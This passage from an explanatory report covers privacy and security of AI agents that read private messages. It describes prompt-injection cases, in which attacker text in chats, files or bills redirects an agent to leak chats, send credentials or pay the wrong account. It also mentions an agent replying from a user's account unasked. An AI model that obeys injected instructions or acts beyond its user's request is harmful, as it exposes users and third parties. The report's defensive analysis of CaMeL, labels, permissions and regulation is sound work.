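2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs this program and calls the tools.
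3. The interpreter gives Ana's messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns an address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may receive it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter compares the label with the security rules. If the rules don't allow this information to go to this driver, the message isn't sent.

If one of the messages contained an attacker's instructions, only the quarantined model would read them, and it can't use tools or give orders to the planning model. But it could still return a false value, such as the wrong address. CaMeL needs labels as well as two models because the agent could otherwise use a false value and send private information to the wrong person.

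Labels work less well at preventing an agent from simply sharing too much. If Ana put her address and her door code in the same message, both would probably get the same label because they have the same origin. The quarantined model could return them together, and the labels would give the interpreter no way to block the door code while allowing the address.

### How well has CaMeL worked?

In early tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as modest and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it.

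*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a less favourable rerun of the CaMeL tests. Some attacks succeeded with CaMeL's security rules turned off. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The loss of usefulness therefore seems to depend heavily on the models and rules in use, and the 2025 results are a poor guide to what a product would achieve today. In the same tests, a newer design called RANDORI had near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an agent without the defence.

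This approach fails on some tasks because the user wants the agent to follow someone else's text. In one trial, the user asked the agent to read a file and do exactly what it said. With the rules off, the planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained, which put the attacker back in control. Paying a bill raises a similar problem because the agent has to learn from the bill whom to pay. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four separately developed systems had trouble with much the same cases, and suggests that this is a limit of the whole approach.

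Other work in 2026 extends CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* addresses systems with several agents, where one agent might read an attacker's text in a database and pass it to another, whose planning model then treats it as a trusted request. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. The check uses temporal logic, a formal way to state what must or must not happen and in what order.

Hossain and colleagues built a related system that records which sources the agent used to make each file. In the invoice example, the record would show that the attachment came from the full rows. When used as an automatic gate, the system cut harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120 with the first agent and from 110 to 106 with the second.

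Those agents ran on small, fairly old models, and the system had a complete record of what they did. When part of that record was missing and the gate blocked every case it couldn't settle, agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. A personal agent that uses tools from a dozen companies would often have similar gaps in its record.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers who can't rebuild their agents around labels have a simpler guideline in the "Agents Rule of Two". Meta based it on a rule for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, and on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

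- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval. Unlike the trifecta, the rule covers deletions and purchases as well as data theft. However, an agent with only two of the properties could still place a bad order.

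Limiting the rule to a single session makes it more practical. An agent could read a web page in one session and send an email in another, as long as it doesn't keep the page's text in its memory between them. Anthropic expects this carry-over to become a bigger problem as agents remember more, because an instruction saved to memory would load again every time the agent starts.

Muse can have all three properties when a user connects a mailbox and lets it send email. Meta's own rule then requires supervision, which Sentinel and the user provide. Sentinel decides the cases its policies cover, but the rest go to the user, who may be tired or in a hurry.

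### The chat summary under each defence

The table compares these defences using the earlier example of an agent that summarises the day's chats, one of which contains a stranger's instruction to pass on the other chats. In this version, the agent can also reply.

| Defence | What it would stop | What it would miss | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each message | A reply to the stranger, if the user reads it properly | A reply the user approves without reading | An interruption for every reply |
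| Isolation in a virtual machine | Theft of files and passwords kept outside the machine | A leak of the chats, which the agent needs for its task | No help with tasks that need the excluded files |
| Checks on outgoing actions | Any reply, if the agent has permission only to summarise | A leak inside a reply, if the user has allowed replies to this buyer | Rules to maintain, and some wanted messages blocked |
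| Data labels | The sister's messages going to the stranger, even in an allowed reply | Private details in a message whose label permits sharing | Detailed rules on who may receive what |

Isolation is the least effective control when an agent summarises private information, because that information has to be inside the isolated machine. Limiting the agent's permissions to that task is probably the most worthwhile control, because the harness can then block every outgoing message without asking the user.

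CaMeL would achieve the same result differently. Its plan would be to read the chats, summarise each one and show the user the summaries. The stranger couldn't add a step that sends a reply, because the planning model would have finished the plan before anything read the stranger's message.

Open-ended requests, such as "deal with anything urgent", are the hardest to make safe, and they are the ones people would most like to delegate. The agent can't plan what to do without knowing what the messages say. Either the planning model reads some untrusted text, which weakens the protection, or the agent stops and asks the user what to do about each urgent message.

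None of the four defences would reliably keep a false statement, such as a claim that the landlord has new bank details, out of the summary. Labels could help a little if the agent used them to show the source of each statement. A user who saw that the landlord's new account number came from the man buying the bicycle would be much less likely to pay into it.

A good product would combine several of these controls. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) rates human approval highly for security but poorly for speed and for how much the agent can do alone. It concludes that no single measure covers every risk, and suggests pairings such as approval with a sandbox. For the chat summary, the agent could read and summarise by default without asking, and ask the user only when a task requires messaging someone new.

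*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do. For example, a user may want an agent that can send messages without wanting it to send one for every task.

### When the user gives the instruction

Most of these defences treat the user's request as trustworthy, so an attacker can exploit them by persuading the user to make a harmful request. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted in a prompt that made Claude Code send out login credentials. Model-level filters handle such cases badly because the agent is doing what the user asked. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

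If the stranger with the bicycle persuaded the user to ask the agent to send him the other chats, requiring the user's approval would probably fail too, since people seldom refuse an action they have just requested. CaMeL's planning model would include sending the chats in its plan, because it bases the plan on the user's request.

Limits that apply whatever the user asks for can still work. Anthropic says its exercise called for network traffic rules that block the upload regardless of intent, and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach. In the chat example, a fixed rule that the sister's messages may go only to saved contacts would stop the leak, if the user couldn't switch it off with a click mid-task.

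Rules that stop an agent from sending private information to strangers will sometimes block things users want to do. Few users need an agent to send a stranger a password or login code, so a firm block on those would rarely get in their way. But a user might have a good reason to forward their sister's message about her hospital appointment to a new doctor, and the same rule would block it.

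## Should messaging services be able to keep agents out?

The protections described so far depend on the agent's user, its maker or the company behind the operating system. The user's sister, who wrote about her hospital appointment, has no say in any of them. A messaging service could refuse agents on behalf of everyone in a conversation, and Signal has asked operating-system makers for the tools to do so. There is a good case for giving Signal those tools, as long as any service that uses them also keeps its own AI out and lets screen readers work. Otherwise a ban could shield a company's own assistant from competition or shut disabled people out of chats.

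### A promise to everyone in the chat

An encrypted messaging service promises confidentiality to everyone in a chat. If one member connects a cloud-based agent, as Whittaker warned, that person alone breaks the service's promise to all of them.

The other people in a conversation can do little about one participant's agent, because most of their settings cover only their own devices. The messaging service supplies the app at both ends, so it is best placed to apply one rule to the whole conversation.

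A veto over agents could stop one from searching years of chats to answer a single question, though it couldn't stop someone from photographing a screen or retyping a message.

### What Signal and EFF ask for

In a May 2025 post on Signal's blog, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) asked operating-system makers, especially those that ship AI agents, to let app developers block system-level AI from accessing sensitive information in their apps. Microsoft's Recall, which stores screenshots, already skips private browser windows by default, and jlund argues that private messages deserve at least the same caution. Signal says it will stop supporting any platform that is no longer a suitable foundation for a private app.

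The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says system-level AI should never have access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. It also wants messaging apps to give users an accessible way to turn AI features off. EFF asks Apple and Google to add a permission, like the one for location, that lets users block the phone's AI from a particular app. It also asks for clearer documentation and a mode that keeps all AI processing on the device, which Samsung already offers.

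Signal wants the app's developer to be able to refuse agents access, while EFF wants the phone's owner to decide. Under EFF's proposal, a user who opts in still exposes the messages of everyone who writes to them. Whittaker and Tiwari's later proposal would block agents by default but let the user lift the block.

EFF's review of phone assistants shows why an app might need more than the right to decline an official integration. WhatsApp let users link it to Google's Gemini so that Gemini could write and send their messages. By default, Google kept the text, used it for training and could have people review it. Signal offered no such link, but users could still let Google's Utilities feature read and summarise their notifications, including Signal's. EFF couldn't find out what Google collected from those notifications. Apple said it generated its notification summaries on the device.

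### Signal's screen security

In May 2025, Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its Windows 11 app by default. The app marks its window as protected content, a Windows feature that video services use to prevent copying, so any program that takes a screenshot gets a blank area in place of the window. jlund writes that Signal had no better option because Recall gave developers no settings of their own.

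ITdaily's *Signal Closes Windows Recall's Eyes* reports that Recall is off by default and that users can exclude apps from it. However, Microsoft doesn't treat messaging apps as sensitive unless the user marks them that way, and Signal's setting changes that default only for Signal.

Signal's screenshot-blocking setting can make the app harder for some disabled people to use. jlund acknowledges that screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly with the setting on. Users can turn it off in Signal's privacy menu after a warning, but someone who does so to use a magnifier also lets Recall and every other screenshot program see the window.

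The setting also protects only the computer it is on. Signal's support page *Screen Security* warns that the setting can't prevent someone else from taking a screenshot on their own device. Blocking screenshots on Windows also wouldn't have stopped Muse from reading Signal messages in Reuters' tests, which used an Android phone and a Mac.

### WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy

WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) describes a setting that stops everyone in a chat from exporting it, automatically downloading its media or using its messages for AI features. WhatsApp recommends the setting for groups whose members may not know each other well, such as a health support group.

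This setting comes closer than Signal's to protecting the sister, because her choice can limit what her brother's app does. WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's development, reports that it also stops people from using Meta AI, the platform's own AI, in the chat. When the setting is off, a member can ask Meta AI a question in the chat, and EFF explains that end-to-end encryption doesn't cover that exchange.

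But the setting is off by default, and members have to turn it on for each chat. EFF says it disables "some" Meta AI features. Members can still forward messages, and WhatsApp doesn't list screenshots among the things the setting blocks. Because WhatsApp's app enforces the setting, it is unlikely to stop an agent that reads the screen or the phone's notifications. WhatsApp says the setting gives people "greater confidence that no one can take what is being said outside the chat". That claim is too strong if a member has such an agent.

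Messaging services have more control over bots and link previews. A bot connects through an interface that the service runs, so the service can refuse it or limit what it receives. A service whose app fetches link previews can turn them off, which would close the leak that PromptArmor demonstrated. Neither measure affects an agent running on a member's own laptop.

### The case for letting users choose

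A person who receives a message can already keep, search and translate it with software of their choice. It isn't obvious why the sender's messaging service should decide which software they use. Writing for EFF, Budington (2026) argues in *European Court* that interoperability (making one product work with another) lets users decide what serves them best, instead of leaving that decision to the device's manufacturer or the largest company in the market.

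The choice of assistant matters a great deal to some disabled people. Someone who can't type may need software that reads a chat and presses the send button, as an agent does. A screen reader usually speaks the text aloud on the device, whereas most agents send it to a company, so an operating system could in principle allow one and block the other. Apple's macOS 27.3 beta partly does this by separating Accessibility from the permission to automate other apps. But a cloud-based assistant that a blind person might use to describe photos in a family chat is both an accessibility tool and a privacy risk to the family.

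A veto also gives messaging companies power over their competitors. Apple, Google and Meta all have their own assistants, and each could exclude a rival's and cite privacy as the reason. Two European disputes show how hard it can be to tell whether a privacy objection is sincere.

### Apple's objection to Meta's requests

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms ("gatekeepers") to give other companies free access to the hardware and software features that their own services use. In December 2024 the European Commission was drafting measures on how Apple should do this for products such as smartwatches. Apple complained that Meta had made at least 15 requests for far-reaching access to Apple's technology. *Apple says Meta is crossing the line* (Chan, 2024) reports Apple's claim that granting them could let Meta read all of a user's messages and emails, see every phone call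 and log their passwords. Meta replied that Apple falls back on baseless privacy arguments whenever it is accused of anticompetitive behaviour.

Apple's warning described the most that Meta could do with the access, which isn't evidence of what Meta planned to do. The warning is easier to take seriously now that Muse can open the message archive on a Mac if given Full Disk Access. But Apple's own assistant also works with people's messages, and Apple will naturally trust itself if it gets to decide which companies to trust.

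The Commission gave Apple little room for a privacy defence. In its decision on Apple's duties, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission held that a gatekeeper may limit access to protect the "integrity" of its system. It also held that lawmakers had considered adding cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access but rejected them. A gatekeeper also can't exclude companies merely because it doesn't trust them, since outsiders can't verify trust.

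In July 2026, the EU's General Court dismissed all of Apple's challenges to the application of the Digital Markets Act to iOS and the App Store (Kitson, *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules*, 2026). Apple could still appeal on points of law (South China Morning Post, *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech*, 2026). The outcome of Meta's individual requests is unclear.

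The Commission's reasoning works well against a gatekeeper that wants to keep competitors out, but it doesn't address the privacy of people who message the user. The integrity of an operating system concerns the user's phone, and a friend's private messages can be exposed even when the phone works perfectly. Other privacy law still applies to whoever receives the messages, but the friend has no say in whether they are shared.

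### What the Commission decided about Android

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission applied the same rule to AI assistants. Google must give other companies' assistants access to 11 Android features that Gemini uses, such as reading the screen and acting inside other apps. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for nearly all of this.

Apps can block two of these features. An assistant can search the data that an app stores on the phone, or carry out tasks such as "send a message" inside the app, only if both the app and the user allow it. A messaging service could therefore let an assistant send messages that the user dictates without letting it search the archive. That would help people who can't type and still protect everyone who writes to them.

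Google can't use this veto to keep competitors out of Gmail, Messages and several of its other apps, because it has to make those apps available to outside assistants through Android.

Going by the Commission's explanation, an assistant that operates apps through the screen needs only the user's consent. Using "screen automation", it opens apps in a separate virtual window and operates them in the background. Signal for Android has a setting that blocks screenshots on the user's own phone, but it is unclear whether this would block such an assistant. If apps can't refuse screen automation, their veto over stored data will be much less useful.

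The European Commission's examples show how easily the other person in a conversation is overlooked. In one, an assistant displays the user's flight number when their partner asks for it in a message. To do this unprompted, the assistant has to read the partner's message. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) also lists suggested replies in chat apps among the benefits. These features require the user's consent but not the other person's.

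As a safeguard, the decision lets Google restrict five sensitive features, including screen automation and access to stored app data, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent bodies will certify assistants, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen isn't one of the five features, but the user must still consent to it on the same terms as for Google's services.

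*Keeping the Gate* points out that this seems inconsistent with the Apple decision. The Commission had told Apple that a gatekeeper can't choose who benefits from access, yet it now lets Google help decide which competitors qualify. One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is difficult to test objectively. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. The analysis suggests that the Commission sees agents as riskier than connected devices such as watches. That would be a sensible reason to treat them differently, given how often attackers have succeeded in tests, but the Commission's explanation mentions no equivalent certification for Gemini.

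### WhatsApp's ban on outside assistants

Meta pre-installed Meta AI in WhatsApp in March 2025. On 15 October, it introduced terms that barred other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. Meta AI was then the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority was the first to act. In July 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Meta had abused its dominant position by giving Meta AI more prominence in WhatsApp than competing services (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). The authority widened the case to cover the new terms and, on 24 December, ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy while it investigated. According to GDN Online, Meta said that it would appeal and that chatbots were straining systems not designed for them.

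The European Commission opened its own case that December, after complaints from smaller companies, including the developer of the assistant Poke. In March 2026 Meta let outside assistants back in for a fee. The Commission found that the fee had the same effect in practice as the ban, and in April it extended its case to Italy, as PPC Land reports. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before October 2025. This was only the second such emergency order under the current regulation, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The case falls under ordinary competition law, not the Digital Markets Act.

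Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use for free a product that European businesses pay for. It said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026, but the main investigation is still pending and the Commission hasn't yet made a final finding that Meta broke the law. The outcome of Meta's appeal is unconfirmed.

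MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists the arguments that the Commission rejected: that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored real access. None of these arguments is about privacy, and a privacy defence would have been weak. An assistant on the business interface is a contact, so it would see a friend's message only if the user forwarded it. Excluding ChatGPT while Meta AI stayed didn't protect the friend's privacy, because the user could forward the same message to Meta AI.

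A rule that kept every assistant, including Meta AI, out of conversations between friends would have been much easier to defend. The Commission's order allows such a rule, because it restores access to the business interface but doesn't give anyone a right to read private chats.

### Who decides for a group?

Competition law isn't designed to decide who can let an agent into a chat that belongs to several people, but that question underlies both disputes. The members may disagree about agents, and at present one of them can usually let an agent in without asking the others.

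Requiring everyone's agreement would go to the other extreme, because one objector would often keep agents out of a group whose members mostly like them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a group of eleven has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest. All eleven would then agree only about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31).

A setting like Advanced Chat Privacy also lets anyone who objects restrict everyone in the chat, but it allows AI features until someone turns it on. That suits a group planning a weekend away but works badly for a support group whose members don't know the setting exists. A messaging service could reasonably turn it on by default in chats that people have marked as sensitive. Members could then change it together, with the change visible to everyone.

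An outright ban could also backfire. If a service refuses every official connection, people who want help with their messages may turn to agents that read the screen or the stored archive, where the service can't see or limit them. With an official connection, the service can tell the group that an agent is present and restrict what the agent can read. The most useful veto would therefore also cover the screen and notifications, with an exception for assistive technology. Only operating system makers can provide that.

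### Should the platform's own agent follow the same rule?

Signal has no assistant to promote, so its request is easier to trust than a similar one from Apple, Google or Meta. When a platform has its own assistant, people can check whether the platform's privacy rule also applies to that assistant. Advanced Chat Privacy does fairly well on this test because it restricts Meta AI. The terms Meta introduced in October 2025 fail the test because they don't restrict Meta AI at all.

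A platform can treat assistants equally and still take into account that some are safer than others. An assistant that summarises messages on the phone exposes less than one that sends them to a server. If a messaging service admitted only assistants that process messages on the device, the rule could favour Apple's summaries at first, but competitors could meet it too. The Android decision makes this easier by giving other companies' assistants equal access to the AI models already installed on the phone.

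On-device processing wouldn't be enough on its own. jlund notes that a local model with the right permissions could still scan someone's files and build a profile for advertisers. A fair rule would also have to limit what any assistant, including the platform's own, may store or share from a conversation.

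## What do the law and regulators require?

EU data-protection law gives rights to everyone a message is about, including people who have never used an agent. A company that runs a cloud agent therefore has duties to all the members of a group chat, even if only one of them chose the agent and the messaging app did not try to block it. The extent of those duties is less clear. Regulators have begun to publish guidance and warnings about agents, but most of the binding law is older than the products.

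### Searching a group chat under EU law

Suppose Niamh, who lives in Dublin, asks a cloud agent which of her friends offered to lend her a tent. The agent searches two years of a twelve-person group chat and sends the most promising passages to its maker's servers, where the model reads them. One passage contains the offer, and another mentions that Tom missed last summer's camping trip because he was being treated for depression.

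The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any automated handling of information about an identifiable person. Searching the chat, sending passages to a server and having a model read them all clearly count as processing, and the passages are personal data about Tom and the others.

Niamh herself probably has no duties under the GDPR, because it exempts people's purely personal or household activities. Its preamble gives correspondence as an example. The EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court refused to apply it to a woman who had put details about her parish colleagues on a public web page, and in *Ryneš* (2014), it refused to apply it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Niamh shared the chat with one service to find a tent, which is closer to keeping an address book than to publishing a web page,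 although someone could argue that she took the chat out of the private sphere when she let a company's servers read it. If she had searched the chat for customers for her business, the exemption wouldn't apply.

The exemption doesn't cover the company that makes the agent. Under the same preamble, the GDPR applies to businesses that provide the means for household processing. Lawyers can dispute whether the company is a controller or a processor. A controller decides why and how to process personal data and has most of the duties, while a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The company could argue that Niamh decides what to look for and that it merely carries out her request.

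That argument seems weak for a consumer product. The company chose the model and decided how much of the chat the agent retrieves and how long to keep the record, while Niamh could only accept or decline. If the company were only a processor, Niamh would be the controller, and because she is exempt, nobody would owe Tom a controller's full duties. The company is clearly a controller when it uses the messages for its own purposes, such as training a model.

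Roles are harder to sort out when an agent calls on other companies' tools. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), included this problem in its January 2026 list of new risks from agents. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that Spain's regulator, the AEPD, expects the controller to design and document the data flows.

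### Does the company need Tom's permission?

A controller needs a lawful basis for processing each person's data. Niamh's consent covers only her own data. Her contract with the agent's maker isn't a lawful basis for processing Tom's data either, because the contract would have to be with Tom himself. The company could ask Tom for consent, but it will probably rely on "legitimate interests", which don't require his permission.

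The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, concern the collection of training data from websites, not agents. But the test for legitimate interests is the same, and a company has to meet all three conditions:

1. The company or someone else has a legitimate interest. Niamh's wish to find a tent would do.
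2. The processing is necessary for that interest. This is doubtful if the agent could have searched for the word "tent" on her laptop and sent three messages to the server instead of long stretches of conversation.
3. The interests and rights of the other people don't take precedence. Tom wrote to eleven friends and had no reason to expect that a company would read his message. His position is weaker if the company deletes the text at once and stronger if it keeps a profile of him.

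The answer therefore depends on how the company built the agent, and the ICO reached a similar conclusion about agents in general. A search could pass this test if it is well designed, but probably not if it copies the whole archive to a server in case Niamh asks something else later.

Tom's remark about his depression is a much harder problem for the company. Health data is "special category" data under the GDPR, so a controller needs a further justification to process it, and legitimate interests don't qualify. Explicit consent would, as would Tom having "manifestly made public" the information, but he hasn't consented and he made the remark in a private chat. The GDPR also has no general exception for sensitive data that a company comes across by accident, although the company would have a fair practical point if it replied that it was looking for a tent and couldn't know the remark was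 there before reading it.

Taken strictly, this reasoning would also cause trouble for ordinary webmail, which has handled messages about other people's illnesses for decades. Regulators may therefore hesitate to apply it to every search. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, which covers the very similar UK law, tells organisations to check whether an agent might use or infer special category data. If it might, they need a valid justification, or they could consider technical measures that restrict the agent's ability to do so.

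A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of communications and of information stored on people's devices. A company generally needs a user's consent to read what is on their laptop, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. Niamh's request probably satisfies that rule. It is debatable whether the directive also requires consent from the friends who wrote the messages.

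### What the company may do with the messages

Even with a lawful basis, the company may use the messages only for a specified purpose or a compatible one (purpose limitation), and may process only what that purpose requires (data minimisation). Both principles are settled law, but they are hard to apply to an agent because its maker doesn't know what the user will ask for next and may be tempted to define the purpose as "helping the user".

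The ICO warns against purposes this broad. It also says organisations shouldn't give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". Some of the people it consulted at least partly disagreed, because they thought an agent with more context would learn faster and give more personal results. Others wanted users to choose in advance what the agent could read for each task, which is the approach the law favours.

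In Niamh's case, the agent can find the tent without remembering that Tom was depressed. If it saved this anyway, the note could also become inaccurate once he recovered, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The ICO points out that a mistake in an agent's memory may affect many later decisions.

The company may also have to tell Tom that it is processing his data. A controller that gets someone's data from another source normally has to inform that person within a month. The ICO calls processing that people don't know about "invisible processing", and people can't use their rights over it if they are unaware of it. An exception applies where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and the EDPB accepts that web scrapers can sometimes rely on it. An agent's maker may know Tom only by a first name and a phone number, and a message about his depression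 from an unknown company is unlikely to reassure him. But even if the exception applies, the company must put other safeguards in place.

Controllers and processors must also keep data secure, to a standard that suits the risk. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. A company would find this difficult if it gave its agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta and put no limits on where the data could go, since the danger is well known. A controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

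### What regulators have said about agents

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies, made the clearest intervention so far on 4 December 2026. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents extracted from private messages, but promised not to after talks with the regulator. The DPC considers such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and says it does not comply with the GDPR.

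The statement came two days after OpenAI opened dots to more subscribers, including in Europe, but it names no company. It is good news for Tom because the regulator explicitly considered people who write to an agent's user and probably don't know the agent exists. The companies made commitments, but the Data Protection Commission has not published a formal decision that a court could review. The statement covers only training, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may read Tom's message to answer Niamh's question. The Commission is still looking into other data-protection problems with agents.

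The ICO has published more about agents than most regulators, but little of it is binding. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* says that the January report expressly isn't guidance. In May the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI. On 8 October it published a call for evidence, which sets out how it reads existing law and asks companies how they comply. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) says that the answers will also inform a statutory code. The code will matter more than the call for evidence because the ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law.

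The ICO's questions suggest what the code might require. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence, eight of them about transparency. The ICO asks how companies keep users' data apart and whether their logs would reveal tampering. It also asks about summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did "and with whose data". Such a trail would help someone like Tom. He has a right to ask a controller what it holds about him, but he usually gets a useful answer only if the company can find his data among Niamh's.

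The ICO considers a company no less responsible when its agent acts by itself. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ICO official Richard Nevinson said "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" on the day the ICO opened the call for evidence. The ICO also thinks suppliers can't leave all the safeguards to their customers, since members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to set them up.

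Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, published guidelines on agents in February 2026. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* explains how organisations can manage the peculiarities of agents, but does not judge any particular product. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the guidelines relate the GDPR's main duties to features such as planning and memory.

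Other authorities have issued warnings. On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority warned of major security risks in OpenClaw and similar agents. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, who applies the territory's own law and not mainland China's, also published a statement about OpenClaw. *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*, a notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, repeats the commissioner's concern that such tools may request extensive system permissions. A warning creates no new duty, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to argue later that a leak was unforeseeable.

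### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act adds little protection for a group chat. It leaves personal data mainly to the GDPR, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Most agents count as "AI systems" under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk ones. These include safety components of certain products, and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education, employment and justice, but not an agent used to find a tent.

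A general-purpose agent could still qualify as high-risk under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An agent that its provider promotes for sorting job applications might therefore come under the high-risk rules even if most people use it for email.

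Those stricter rules don't apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for makers of general-purpose models already apply. AI systems that deal directly with people must also already be designed to let them know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. In Europe, that duty could have helped Matt Robb's buyer when Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. It wouldn't help Tom, because Niamh's agent reads his messages but never talks to him.

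Makers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice lists four to consider in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A privacy risk counts only if it stems from the model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect across the EU and can spread widely. A leak of one person's diagnosis would not qualify, but a flaw that exposed millions of mailboxes might.

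Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents poorly because its drafters assumed that a system has a defined purpose and fairly stable risks when it goes on sale. For instance, its data rules for high-risk systems cover training, validation and test data, but a personal agent's main privacy problem is the messages it fetches once in use. An organisation may also have to assess a high-risk system's privacy risks before deploying it, when it can't yet know what the agent will read or why.

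Responsibility is also split awkwardly. The company that makes the model has continuing duties but often can't see how an agent uses it. The company that runs the agent can see more, but its duties mostly apply before launch. This is less of a problem where one company does both, as OpenAI and Meta do with their own agents.

The Act's closest rule on prompt injection requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, including with inputs designed to cause a mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues think the rule's list of vulnerabilities poorly fits attacks that combine several harmless-looking steps. For most of their analysis, they assume the agent is high-risk and runs on one of the most capable models, so that both sets of duties apply. An ordinary personal agent would usually get less protection than even their critique suggests.

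### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies largely on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, a company would be deceiving users if it said its agent read only the apps they had connected, but the agent also read other apps through notifications and the difference mattered to them.

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Someone in Tom's position can't avoid an agent he doesn't know about. But the FTC would probably need evidence of harm to many people, and it generally can't fine a company for a first offence under this law.

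California's privacy law treats the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages as sensitive, unless the business holding them was the intended recipient. Californians can tell a company covered by the law to limit its use of this information, even if they aren't its customers. They can also sue if certain kinds of data, including medical information, are stolen because a company failed to maintain reasonable security.

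Wiretapping laws might also help a plaintiff. Federal law generally lets one participant in a conversation consent to its interception, while California requires everyone's consent. The plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the agent intercepted a message in transit. That would be difficult if the agent searched an old archive, but easier if it read each message as it arrived.

NIST works on agent security through CAISI, which ran the hijacking tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They can still influence a lawsuit, because a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may compare its conduct with published good practice.

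A proposal in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it is not law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it. It would not override stronger state laws. The liability rule would matter a great deal to people like Tom, who have no contract with the developer. Much would depend on the final wording, since a developer could argue that a hijacked agent's actions were not "unintended" because the criminal who hijacked it intended them.

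### Lawyers, doctors and other people with secrets to keep

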